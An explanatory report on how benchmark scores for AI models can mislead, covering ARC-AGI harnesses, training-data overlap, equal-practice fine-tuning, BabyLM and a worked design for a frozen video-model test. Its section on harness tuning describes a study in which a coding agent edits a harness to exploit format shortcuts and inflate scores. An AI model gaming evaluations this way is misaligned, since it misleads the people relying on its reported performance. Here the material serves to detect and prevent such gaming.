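Astra leads Argon by 20 points with the Standard harness, but by less than three with adapters. A reader who saw only the first column would overestimate how much the models differ as people use them. In the second column, both models score near the maximum, so a reader can no longer tell which is better.

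More computation does not explain the higher scores, since Astra's runs with the adapter cost less than those with the Standard harness at every effort level in the table. By contrast, an earlier harness for ARC-AGI-2 raised both score and cost. According to Chollet and colleagues, the company Poetiq had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers, which raised its score from 31% to 54% but increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

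The choice of harness should therefore depend on what the score is meant to measure. The Standard harness is needed to measure how well a model manages with limited notes, and the adapter is needed to measure what it can do in normal use. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. Comparing one company's adapter score with another's standard score would be a mistake. So would crediting better models alone for the rise from 7.78% in July, the best verified score on the semi-private games at the time, to 99.9% in September. With the organisers' harness in both cases, the best score rose from 7.78% to 62.7%, still a very large gain in two months.

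The adapter poses a risk to secrecy. In OpenAI's own version, the test software sends an identifier for the previous response, and OpenAI's servers use it to retrieve the reasoning, so the company must store a record of the game at least until the game ends. If the organisers used that method on semi-private games, they would be relying on the provider to delete the record afterwards.

### The results of December 2026

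ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier. Four teams passed 85%, the organisers' target for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the system ran offline on hidden puzzles.

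A score of 91.25% on 120 puzzles has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so luck cannot explain the rise. A leak through a commercial provider is also unlikely, because no provider received the private puzzles. Entrants had other advantages over those of 2025, because they could start from the previous winners' published code and from much stronger open models.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. The system uses an openly available language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to fit on the contest's hardware. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several copies of the model independently write and test programs that turn the first grid of each example into the second. Another step inspects and revises their answers.

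The same team's system for ARC-AGI-3 scored 75.56% on that leaderboard. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code as it plays, and it does not train its weights on the test games. But in each contest, one of the two final entries used weights the team had trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Frieder attributes the results to the combination of many such choices.

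The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the fully private games of ARC-AGI-3, using an offline system with no access to the secret games. Astra scored 99.9%, but on games that ARC Prize had to send to OpenAI. Tufa Labs' result shows that a system can do well on such games without a leak, though it doesn't rule out a leak in Astra's case.

### What a secret set can show when its style is public

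ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as "purpose-built" methods "specifically designed for the ARC Prize". Chollet originally aimed to test systems on problems that nobody had designed or trained them for. Keeping the puzzles secret prevents contestants from knowing the exact problems, but it doesn't prevent them from preparing their systems for problems of that kind.

How much this matters depends on how many secret puzzles follow rules that a system has already practised. Call that share c, and call the system's accuracy on the other puzzles n. Even if the system solves every practised kind of puzzle, its total score S cannot exceed c + (1 − c)n. Therefore

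n ≥ (S − c) / (1 − c)

The table applies this to the two winning scores.

| Share of puzzles with practised rules | Minimum accuracy on the rest, 2025 winner (24.03%) | Minimum accuracy on the rest, 2026 winner (91.25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6% | 90.3% |
| 25% | 0% | 88.3% |
| 50% | 0% | 82.5% |
| 75% | 0% | 65.0% |
| 90% | 0% | 12.5% |

NVARC could have reached its score by solving only familiar kinds of puzzle if these made up a quarter of the set, whereas Chen's score would require them to make up more than nine-tenths. Chen's higher score is therefore better evidence of an ability to handle new rules, even though the 2026 entrants had more time to prepare.

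No one has measured c, and it has no exact value because a rule can be partly familiar. Case and Danger's hand-written patterns solved about 13% of the public evaluation puzzles. Faisal also mentions a 76-million-parameter network, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. A network that small has little room for general knowledge, so most of its score probably comes from practice with this type of puzzle and from test-time training. Neither figure is an upper limit, since a larger system with more practice puzzles could cover more.

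An organiser could narrow the range by asking people who know the public puzzles well to sort the secret ones by how familiar their rules seem, before any system attempts them. ARC Prize could then publish the score for each group without revealing any puzzles. If a system did almost as well on the least familiar group as on the most familiar, practice with known rules would be a poor explanation for its success. With 120 puzzles, the score for a group of 30 would have a standard error of up to nine points, so only a large difference between groups would be noticeable.

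ARC Prize has chosen to replace the format instead. Its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* states that 2026 is ARC-AGI-2's last year in the official contest. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. A new format forces every developer to start over, but the effect lasts only until enough examples are public. The best commercial models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in six months.

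## Language models: reporting, equalising or fixing the training data

ARC-AGI-3 removed developers' head start for a few months by changing the format, but most language benchmarks keep the same format for years, so developers know what the questions look like and prepare their models for them to different degrees. Freezing a model stops further training but does not undo this preparation. If one frozen model scores 70% and another 60%, the first may have more of the tested ability, or its developer may have put more practice questions into the training data.

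Researchers have tried asking developers to report what their training data contain, giving every model the same extra training, and limiting how much text a model may be trained on.

### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested equal practice on 56 openly available language models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They compared models from before and after November 2023 because developers were reporting practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining around that time. Their main benchmarks were MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test on which MMLU-Pro builds, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.

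Newer models may also have used more computation in pretraining, which raises scores by itself. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining computation, c is the value of log C at which models begin to score above chance, r is the accuracy expected from guessing, and ε is random error. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones with the same pretraining computation.

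They estimated C as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama 2 7B, from July 2023, and OLMo 1.7 7B, from April 2024, both have 7 billion weights and learned from 2 trillion tokens. Each therefore used about

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

Suppose that MMLU scores start to rise from 25% at 10²² operations and gain 15 points with each tenfold increase. The older model's 8.4 × 10²² operations are 0.92 of a tenfold step above 10²² on a logarithmic scale, so the equation predicts a score of 25 + 0.92 × 15 = 38.8%. For the newer model, it adds the 7.3-point lead that the researchers measured on MMLU, which gives 38.8 + 7.3 = 46.1%.

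Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data and fitted the equation again. They used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. As a check, they also created the suspected advantage themselves by fine-tuning copies of the older models on practice data, then compared the copies with the originals. The table gives their results in percentage points.

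| Comparison | Benchmark | Lead before equal practice | Size of difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer models against older ones | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice against the same models without it | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with practice against the same models without it | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. Practice alone gave the older models a lead about as large as the newer models' lead, and equal practice removed both.

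Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation for the lead on MMLU. MMLU questions normally come with four lettered options, and the model answers with a letter. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead measured the probability a model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, the newer models' lead disappeared, although the questions were the same. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, newer models led only after the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options. Their lead apparently came from skill at multiple-choice questions rather than greater knowledge.

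Giving models equal practice also changed conclusions about particular models. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved 21. Before the adjustment, models trained on both English and Chinese text led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. The adjustment removed that lead too, which a reader might otherwise have credited to the Chinese text.

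Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend making this kind of practice standard in benchmarking. They argue that it could reduce disagreement between benchmarks meant to measure similar skills.

### Where equal practice falls short

The adjustment assumes that practice eventually stops helping and that every model has reached that point. Otherwise, a model with earlier practice keeps some of its advantage. On MMLU-Pro, the newer models' lead fell only from about 3.0 points to 2.4 and remained statistically significant. The practice questions mostly had four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed six wrong options from each question, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and could have been due to chance. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the lead shrank by only a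 third. The practice may have been a poor match for these problems too, or the newer models may really have been better at hard mathematics.

Although the adjustment removes their lead, the newer models did solve more of GSM8K's problems without extra training, which is what matters to someone who wants to use them as they are. The adjustment explains where the lead came from.

Equal practice also takes much more computing time. Fine-tuning the models took about 10,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, compared with about 400 for testing them. The tester also needs suitable practice data and permission to change the models' weights, which developers of commercial models may not give. If a developer trained its model on better private practice data than the tester has, equal practice may not remove that model's advantage.

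The researchers compare their proposal to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The comparison works for a contest, but a controlled test is more like a medical examination, where preparation can hide what the examiner wants to know. If a tester ignored InfLevel's ban on training and fine-tuned every video model on the benchmark's cup videos, the models' scores could converge whether or not any of them had predicted that objects would fall before the fine-tuning.

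### Reporting overlap with the test

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, propose that any developer who publishes a score on a public benchmark should also release the training data or report how much of the benchmark they contain. They examined 30 developers' main models, using results published before September 2024:

| What the developer made public | Models |
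|---|---|
| Training data that anyone can search | 4 |
| Overlap statistics or a description of how it filtered out test items | 5 |
| Neither, or too little detail to interpret | 21 |

To calculate an overlap statistic, a developer usually cuts the test items into short runs of words or characters, searches the training data for them, and might then report the share of items with a match. The developer has to decide how long the runs should be, whether near matches count, and how many matches make an item suspect, so two developers with identical data could report different numbers.

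Even a rough figure can be useful. If a model scores 80% and 10% of the items overlap with its training data, its accuracy on the other items must be at least

(0.80 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 77.8%

even if it answered every overlapping item correctly from memory. The copied items therefore cannot account for most of the score. Without the statistic, a reader has no such limit.

The formula's reliability depends on the search. Zhang and colleagues point out that matching strings misses translations, summaries and paraphrases. It also cannot distinguish between kinds of match, such as a leaked question, a quotation from a news article and a stock phrase. Even a stock phrase can be informative if it opens many law-school admission questions, because a match then suggests that the training data contain such questions or similar ones. A single statistic can hardly capture these differences, so they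 suggest that future work could develop finer measures.

Searching by meaning can find more overlap between training and test data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* compares the complete instructions for each training task with the full problem or user request from each test item. For simulated conversations, it includes requirements that the user would normally reveal gradually. But it leaves out reference answers and scoring criteria, so it would miss a leaked answer key that did not repeat the questions.

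Neither method measures how much a model benefits from training data that resembles the test, such as the practice questions made from templates for VSI-Bench. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reports could eventually cover similarity between whole tasks or subject areas. They prefer the word "overlap" to "contamination" because such similarity is not always a fault.

A developer can publish an overlap analysis and still leave important questions open. GPT-4 is one of the nine models that met the disclosure standard, and OpenAI had said that its results on programming problems from the Codeforces website were free of contamination. Outsiders then found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones.

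### Why developers keep their data private

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave competition and safety as reasons for not describing how the company built its dataset. Copyright is another obvious concern, because a list of sources can help rights holders bring a claim.

These are stronger reasons for withholding the training data than for withholding overlap statistics. A competitor who learns that 4% of a benchmark's items appear in the training data learns almost nothing about the rest of that data. OpenAI itself published an overlap analysis for GPT-4 while keeping the dataset private.

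Incentives are a harder problem, because a developer that reports overlap gives critics a reason to discount its score, while a competitor that reports nothing does not. Zhang and colleagues first tried to get developers to use a common protocol with shared benchmarks and software. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed some interest, but the researchers say that a lack of incentives prevented wide adoption. They now ask each developer to choose its own method and cover only the benchmarks for which it publishes scores. They compare this to expecting statisticians to report confidence intervals.

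Simply asking has had some effect. Three of the nine developers that met the standard did so after the researchers contacted them.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers large public datasets, the main web domains the developer scraped, and the use of licensed, user and synthetic data, but not overlap with benchmarks. A reader could learn that a developer scraped a website containing test questions, but not whether the questions stayed in the data after filtering.

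### BabyLM: a limit on words

The BabyLM challenge limits the amount of training text instead. Its organisers want to find out how a system can learn language from about as many words as a person hears while growing up. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, set these limits for the fourth edition:

| Track | Words in the training text | Words seen in total, counting repeats |
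|---|---|---|
| Strict-Small | 10 million | 100 million |
| Strict | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Multilingual (English, Dutch and Chinese) | 100 million | 1 billion |

The multilingual limits account for how much text each language needs to express the same content. The organisers limit repeats of the training data because children do not hear the same input hundreds of times, and because entrants with more computation had an advantage in earlier results. They do not limit computation, which would be harder for entrants to measure.

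Entrants may use the organisers' text, which includes speech to children, film subtitles and children's stories, or they may choose other sources or write their own. They may also use text from an approved larger model, called an external model. Its output counts towards the limit, but the text it learned from does not. A hundred million words from such a model could carry knowledge from a much larger body of text, although the rules forbid entrants from copying its weights or its probabilities for each word.

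This freedom lets entrants train models on the test task. One of the challenge's tests, BLiMP, is a controlled test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. At ten words per sentence, an entrant could fit a million sentences with the same constructions into 10 million words, a tenth of the Strict limit. These sentences would leave less room for other useful text, but the limit does not rule them out.

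Disclosure makes up for some of this. Anyone who uses their own training text must provide a download link and datasheet for it, so others can search the text for sentences that resemble the tests. Entrants who use an external model must submit the text it generated and any data they used to fine-tune it. They must also provide copies of their own model from set points in training, which would let a researcher see whether a score jumped suddenly.

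The organisers also announce hidden tasks shortly before the deadline. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that the hidden task for that year's two Strict tracks was the English part of Global PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. Entrants had little time to collect practice data for it, but they could still prepare for its format, because much of the challenge also works by comparing the probabilities of two texts.

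Limiting the training text does not make the score itself meaningful. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) describes an entry to the previous edition that scored 65.6% on BLiMP, compared with 70.4% for the organisers' baseline. The entry also did poorly on most other tasks, including a supplement to BLiMP, where it scored 54.8% against the baseline's 63.7%. Its overall score was still higher than the baseline's because it did very well on one task about turning adjectives into nouns. Another of the team's models scored even higher overall, although a mistake had disrupted its training. All the team's submitted models scored between 49.7% and 51.0% on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge on which guessing gives 50%, so differences between entries on that test are weak evidence about their training methods.

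BabyLM's results also come from models trained on very little text. Llama 2 7B was trained on more than a thousand times as much text as the Strict track allows, even counting repeated passes over the data. A method that works well on 100 million words may not help at Llama 2's scale.

### What outsiders can find out without the data

When a developer discloses nothing, an outsider can still compare a model's answers to public questions with its answers to rewritten versions. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, did this for five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, using 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. For every question, they used a language model to write two new versions with the same facts and answer. They then calculated

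D = score on the public version − average score on the two new versions

A model that gets the public version and one of the two new versions right has D = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive average could mean that the model had seen the public wording in training, or that the rewriting made the questions harder.

To separate these explanations, the researchers prepared a negative control of 60 arithmetic and 40 science questions that had never been public, so exposure could not have had any effect. They rewrote these questions in the same way. Any average gap on them had to come from the rewriting or from chance.

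The public questions might still react differently to rewriting. Write Δ for the average gap on the benchmark, b for the part due to rewriting and τ for the part due to exposure, so Δ = τ + b. Nobody can observe b directly. Opoku and Banahene assume that it differs from the gap on the control questions by no more than ρ, which they set at 2 percentage points for their main results. If Δ lies between L and U, and the control gap between L′ and U′, then τ lies between

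L − U′ − ρ and U − L′ + ρ

For the model Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, the benchmark gap was 1.8 points and the control gap 0.8. With the statistical margins that the method requires, the benchmark gap lies between about −2.2 and 5.8 points and the control gap between −4.8 and 6.4. The effect of exposure could therefore be anywhere from

−2.2 − 6.4 − 2 = −10.6 to 5.8 + 4.8 + 2 = 12.6 points

This range includes both zero and a large unfair advantage. None of the five models met the researchers' standard for claiming an effect on either benchmark. That is weak evidence of clean training data, because in simulations a real ten-point advantage met the standard in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC-Challenge audits. A major reason for these low rates was that the audits had only 40 to 60 control questions.

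The value of ρ is a judgement, and a poor choice can make the result misleading. In one simulation, the effect of rewriting differed by 5 points between the benchmark and control questions. With ρ set to zero, intervals that should have contained the true value about 95% of the time did so only 44.5% of the time. A language model drafted both the control questions and the rewrites, whereas people wrote the benchmark, GSM8K.

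A larger problem is that a model can remember a question without depending on its wording. To measure this, Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 of the GSM8K questions and compared the results on those questions with the results on 100 they had left out. They repeated the training four times for each model.

| Test after deliberate training | Gain on the public wording | Gain on the rewritten questions | Gap visible to the audit |
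|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, average of four models | 25 points | 19 points | 6 points |
| ARC-Challenge, one model | 49 points | 51 points | −2 points |

On GSM8K, about 76% of the gain carried over to the rewritten questions, where the audit could not detect it. The uncertainty range is 50% to 113%, so the audit might miss the whole effect. On ARC-Challenge, the rewritten questions kept the original answer options, so the model could choose the option it had memorised. Even when the researchers also rewrote the options, the gain still averaged about 20 points over four runs.

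The models were small and the leak was concentrated, so the percentages may be different for large commercial models. But the results show that a rewriting audit can fail to detect a leak even when a model has learned many of the answers. For outsiders who want proof of a leak, Opoku and Banahene instead recommend testing whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a shuffled order. This test requires access to the model's probabilities.

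Look-alike training data is even harder for outsiders to detect. If a developer trains a model on a million arithmetic problems in GSM8K's style, the model may improve equally on the public questions and their rewrites. Opoku and Banahene accept that their results are consistent with this.

### What a reader can conclude from each

| Approach | What a reader can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
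| Equal practice | Which model does better after the same preparation | What each model could do beforehand |
| Overlap statistics | How much the matching items could have raised the score | The effect of paraphrases and look-alike data |
| Full release of the training data | Whether a suspect collection explains the score, if someone retrains the model without it | Whether the result holds for models too costly to retrain |
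| A limit on training text | Which method achieves more with the same amount of text | Whether an entrant chose text to suit the test |
| An outside audit by rewriting | Whether the public wording gives the model an advantage | Whether the model learned the items in a form that survives rewriting |

For a controlled test of a frozen model, reporting the training data is the most useful of the three remedies, if the report is detailed enough to support an experiment. V-JEPA's developers disclosed enough to test whether tuned data explained its IntPhys score. OpenAI's statement that o3 had trained on public ARC-AGI puzzles was much less informative, because nobody could compare o3 with a version that had not trained on them.

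A developer could make such a comparison without releasing its data. It could train two smaller models, one with the suspected practice material and one with ordinary material of the same length in its place, and publish both scores. The difference between the scores would be direct evidence of how much the practice helped at that size. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's account of what it removed.

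## Designing a frozen-model test: a worked example

Suppose a designer wants to find out whether frozen video models expect an unsupported object to fall. The simplest test would use pairs of computer-rendered clips in which a robot gripper lets go of a box. The box falls in one clip and hangs in the air in the other. A model passes a pair if its prediction error is higher on the clip where the box floats.

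This draft has a serious flaw, because falling is the right answer in every pair. A model that always predicted continued motion would score 100%. V-JEPA 2 might do well for that reason alone, since its error was higher for a ball that stopped, even on a solid platform.

### When every item has the same answer

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same flaw in questions for language models. Most models recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away, although the car has to be there. A model may answer "drive" because it takes this into account or because it tends to choose the cautious option.

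To separate the two, the researchers built 100 scenarios with two versions each. The cautious choice is right in the first version, and a small edit makes it wrong in the second, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp. They then calculated

selectivity = share of cautious choices when caution is right − share when it is wrong

Selectivity here is a different measure from the selectivity of a probe. A model that always chose the cautious option would score 100% on the first version but have a selectivity of zero.

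| | Cautious when right | Cautious when wrong | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the ten models on the first version, but only the fourth-best selectivity. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were also used to choose which scenarios to keep.

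One-sided scoring can also make a useless fix look good. When Li and colleagues told Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions first, its overall score on a looser set of 500 questions rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. But its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the questions where the hidden condition applied, which were the ones the prompt was meant to help with.

### Four clips in place of two

The falling test needs clips in which the box is supported. In the new design, the gripper either releases the box or keeps hold of it. Then the box and gripper either stay still or move down together, side by side, as fast as a falling object.

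| Gripper | Box and gripper | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Lets go | Move down | Yes |
| Lets go | Stay | No |
| Keeps hold | Move down | Yes |
| Keeps hold | Stay | Yes |

Write e for the model's prediction error on a clip. The score for a set is

D = [e(lets go, stay) − e(lets go, down)] − [e(keeps hold, stay) − e(keeps hold, down)]

and the model passes if D is above zero. The first bracket measures how much the model favours downward motion after the gripper lets go. The second measures the same preference while the gripper keeps hold.

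Suppose motion always adds 0.08 to a model's error. Both brackets are then −0.08, so D = 0. The designer counts ties as failures, but random noise would raise such a model's score to about 50%. If the model also predicts that the released box will fall, its error for the floating box might rise by 0.05. D is then 0.05 and the model passes, even though its error is still higher for the falling box. A pass therefore shows that support affects the model's predictions, but not that its error is higher for floating than for falling. The designer should also publish the direct comparison between the floating and falling boxes.

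Each clip lasts 1.3 seconds, so a model can cover it with 32 frames at 24 frames per second. The model can then process the release and the fall together, unlike V-JEPA with InfLevel's cups. The last 0.4 seconds show the outcome, and a box that falls drops about 78 centimetres in that time.

### Listing the rules before rendering

Before rendering anything, the designer lists every rule that might pass and works out what it would score.

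| Rule | First draft | Sets of four | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things keep moving | 100% | About 50% | Clips in which the gripper keeps hold |
| A box high up beside an open gripper is odd | 100% | About 50% | The still box hangs where the fall starts in half of the sets, and where it ends in the other half |
| Floating boxes leave different traces in the rendering | Up to 100% | About 50% | One script moves the objects in all four clips |
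| After a release, the box moves in some direction | 100% | 100% | Two extra clips per set, in which everything rises |
| An open gripper and a still box don't go together | 100% | 100% | Other kinds of support |

The extra clips give a second score, using the same formula with "rise" in place of "stay". A model that expects movement after a release, but no particular kind, should score about 50%.

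The last rule combines both cues, so no crossed design can block it. The designer can only reduce the share of the test it passes, by adding sets where a shelf slides out from under the box and sets where a hook comes loose, since a rule about grippers doesn't help with either. A rule covering every kind of contact would pass the gripper, shelf and hook sets, but it is hard to distinguish from the ability itself.

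The finished test has 60 public development sets, which use only grippers and shelves, and 240 held-out sets, 80 for each kind of support. Hooks remain secret until a model is tested on them.

People should check the sets before any model sees them. Li and colleagues had five people judge every version of 141 candidate scenarios, and kept the scenarios on which at least four agreed and which met several other conditions. Before testing any model on a batch, they recorded its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. When their minimum rating for natural wording turned out to be too strict, they lowered it and logged the change.

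### Running the rules and searching for more

The designer then writes each rule as a short program and runs it on the finished sets. If a rule scores 70% when it should score 50%, there is probably a mistake in the rendering. Scores should also be about 50% for untrained networks and on clips with the support blacked out.

This only tests rules that someone has thought of. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, used a language model to search for simple competitors to published methods. They took 36 prediction tasks from articles in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep learning method. Claude Opus 5 made five separate attempts at each task. In each attempt it wrote one script, which could run for up to 30 minutes without a graphics processor or pretrained weights. The researchers measured

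strength = (script's score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score)

where the trivial score comes from a fixed rule, such as always giving the most common answer. If the trivial score is 50%, the published score 90% and the script's score 88%, the strength is 38/40 = 95%.

Across the 36 tasks, the scripts' median attempts had a median strength of 95.5%, and they matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks. More computing time helped little. On nine tasks, the average strength was 88% for a single attempt and 96% for five hours of repeated attempts, a difference that could be due to chance.

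The scripts weren't always simple. Of the 157 that produced usable predictions, 47 used a neural-network library. The six tasks where the search did worst, all with a strength below one half, provided raw input (sequences, structures or atomic coordinates) instead of tables. A failed search on raw video would therefore be weak evidence that no shortcut exists.

For the falling test, the designer could give such an agent the development sets with their answers, then run its script on the held-out sets. A good score on grippers and shelves would be expected, because the script can learn the two-cue rule from the answers. The script should score about 50% on hooks. A higher score would mean either that it detects contact in general or that something else reveals the answer in every set, and the designer could find out which by reading the script.

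### How many sets?

Suppose the designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a model that truly passes 60% of sets, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when a model is guessing. The formula in Stata's *power oneproportion*, a manual page for statistical software, gives

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194 sets

The number depends heavily on how small a difference the test should detect:

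| True pass rate | Sets needed to distinguish it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

MedCalc's *Sample size calculation*, a page from another statistics program, also gives 47 for the last case.

These are numbers of sets, not clips. The formula assumes independent results, and a single clip has no result in this test because D compares all four clips in a set. A designer who rendered 194 clips would have only 48 complete sets, about enough to detect a model that passes 70%.

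Sets can also depend on one another. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* measures this with the design effect, the factor by which related items increase the required sample. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives it as

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the designer rendered ten sets in each of 24 rooms and results from the same room correlated at 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The 240 sets would then be worth only about 126 independent ones, so each set should have its own room.

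It is easy to mistake repeated runs for independent samples. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment that needed 55 pairs per model by one calculation and ran 468. But those were 13 repetitions of the same 36 tasks, so the researchers had to use 36 as their sample size, and their original calculation no longer applied. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that grouping related questions made the margin of error up to three times as large, and recommends publishing the number of groups beside the number of questions.

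A model must pass at least 136 of 240 independent sets (56.7%) before guessing becomes a poor explanation. A model that guesses would do that well about 2% of the time. If ten models were all guessing, the chance that at least one would reach 136 is about 20%, so the designer needs a stricter threshold when testing many models. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers free software for such corrections. Its analysis of nine language models' published MMLU scores showed that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking could be due to chance.

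### The freeze declaration

Freezing the weights leaves many other choices open, and developers rarely report them all. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) grouped more than 100,000 published results by model, benchmark and measure. In 96.5% of these groups, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing.

For the falling test, the submitter signs this declaration, completing the first five lines before receiving any held-out result:

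| Subject | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Weights | We are testing the file with hash ___. We have not trained it on any of this test's videos and will not change it during the test. |
| Readout | We measure prediction error at layer ___, with ___ frames of context at ___ frames per second. We attach the code. |
| Prompts | We attach the full wording, including any instructions to a model that grades the answers. |
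| Harness | We attach all software that selects, crops or changes what the model receives or produces. |
| Settings | We chose every setting on the 60 development sets, after trying ___ combinations. |
| Held-out runs | We ran the held-out sets once. We also started these runs, which failed or which we repeated: ___. |

The readout line matters because V-JEPA scored 66% on GRASP in one study and 50.7% in another. The last line prevents a submitter from running the test many times and reporting the best result.

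Grading instructions need the same care. When Li and colleagues told a grading model about the hidden condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where that condition no longer applied.

An organiser who receives the weights can check the hash and repeat the run. If a commercial model stays on its developer's computers, the organiser has to take most of the declaration on trust.

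### Tuning the harness around a frozen model

A developer can sign the declaration truthfully and still have tuned the harness to the test. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) studies systems in which the model's weights stay fixed while a coding agent repeatedly edits the harness, sees the resulting scores and tries to improve them.

Testing on fresh tasks exposes a rule that works for only one question, but not a rule that exploits the format of the whole benchmark. In one set of US Treasury documents, for example, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit come directly before a table. A harness could include an instruction to look for units there, which would work just as well on held-out questions.

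To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues built an artificial benchmark of accounting tasks with known shortcuts, then removed them. None of the 208 tasks behind these results had been used for tuning:

| Harness | With shortcuts | Without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9% | 15.2% |
| Tuned with HarnessEvolve, an existing method | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| Tuned with CHASE, the researchers' method | 87.2% | 38.3% |

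HarnessEvolve's gain over the original harness shrank from 11.7 points to 3.0, and the remaining gain could be due to chance. CHASE uses a second agent to look for format changes that leave the tasks intact but eliminate the gain. Once a change is confirmed to do this on fresh tasks, later versions of the harness must also keep their gain when the format is changed that way.

The evidence from real software tasks is weaker. Changing the format reduced HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 points to 3.8, but that is a difference of only five successes in 105 attempts.

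In the falling test, suppose the gripper always let go at frame 22. A tuned harness could then show the model only the frames around that moment, which might raise its score on every held-out set. The designer should therefore vary the timing and prepare a second copy of the held-out sets with different timing, camera positions and file names. Running both the tuned harness and a plain one on both copies gives

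lost gain = (tuned − plain, original copy) − (tuned − plain, changed copy)

A large loss would mean that the tuning had exploited the format. A small loss wouldn't prove that a harness was fair, though. An instruction in the harness to check whether anything was holding the box would work on both copies, but it would supply part of the knowledge that the test is meant to measure. The rules should forbid such hints.

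### What the submitter must say about training data

Reuel and colleagues say that an evaluation report should cover contamination and gaming, among other subjects. Their system shows which information is missing but doesn't penalise the omission. A designer who controls the leaderboard can be stricter and refuse to list a score until every line of the report has an answer, even if the answer is "we will not say". Voluntary reporting has worked badly. Where developers and outsiders had both published results for the same model and benchmark, the developers had reported none of the basic settings and the outsiders had reported about 17%.

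| Statement | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Our training data contain no copies of this test's videos. | Only if they can search the data |
| Our main sources of video are ___. We cannot name the sources of ___% of it. | Partly, by looking at the public collections named |
| We made or selected ___ hours of video to show objects being held, released or dropped. | Only if the data are public |
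| We did / did not use scores on this test to choose training data or a version of the model. | No |
| We finished training on ___. | Yes, if the weights or their hash were public by then |

The third line matters most for look-alike data and is among the hardest to check. Signing it still has some value, because a developer who hides such videos must then make a false statement rather than just leave them out.

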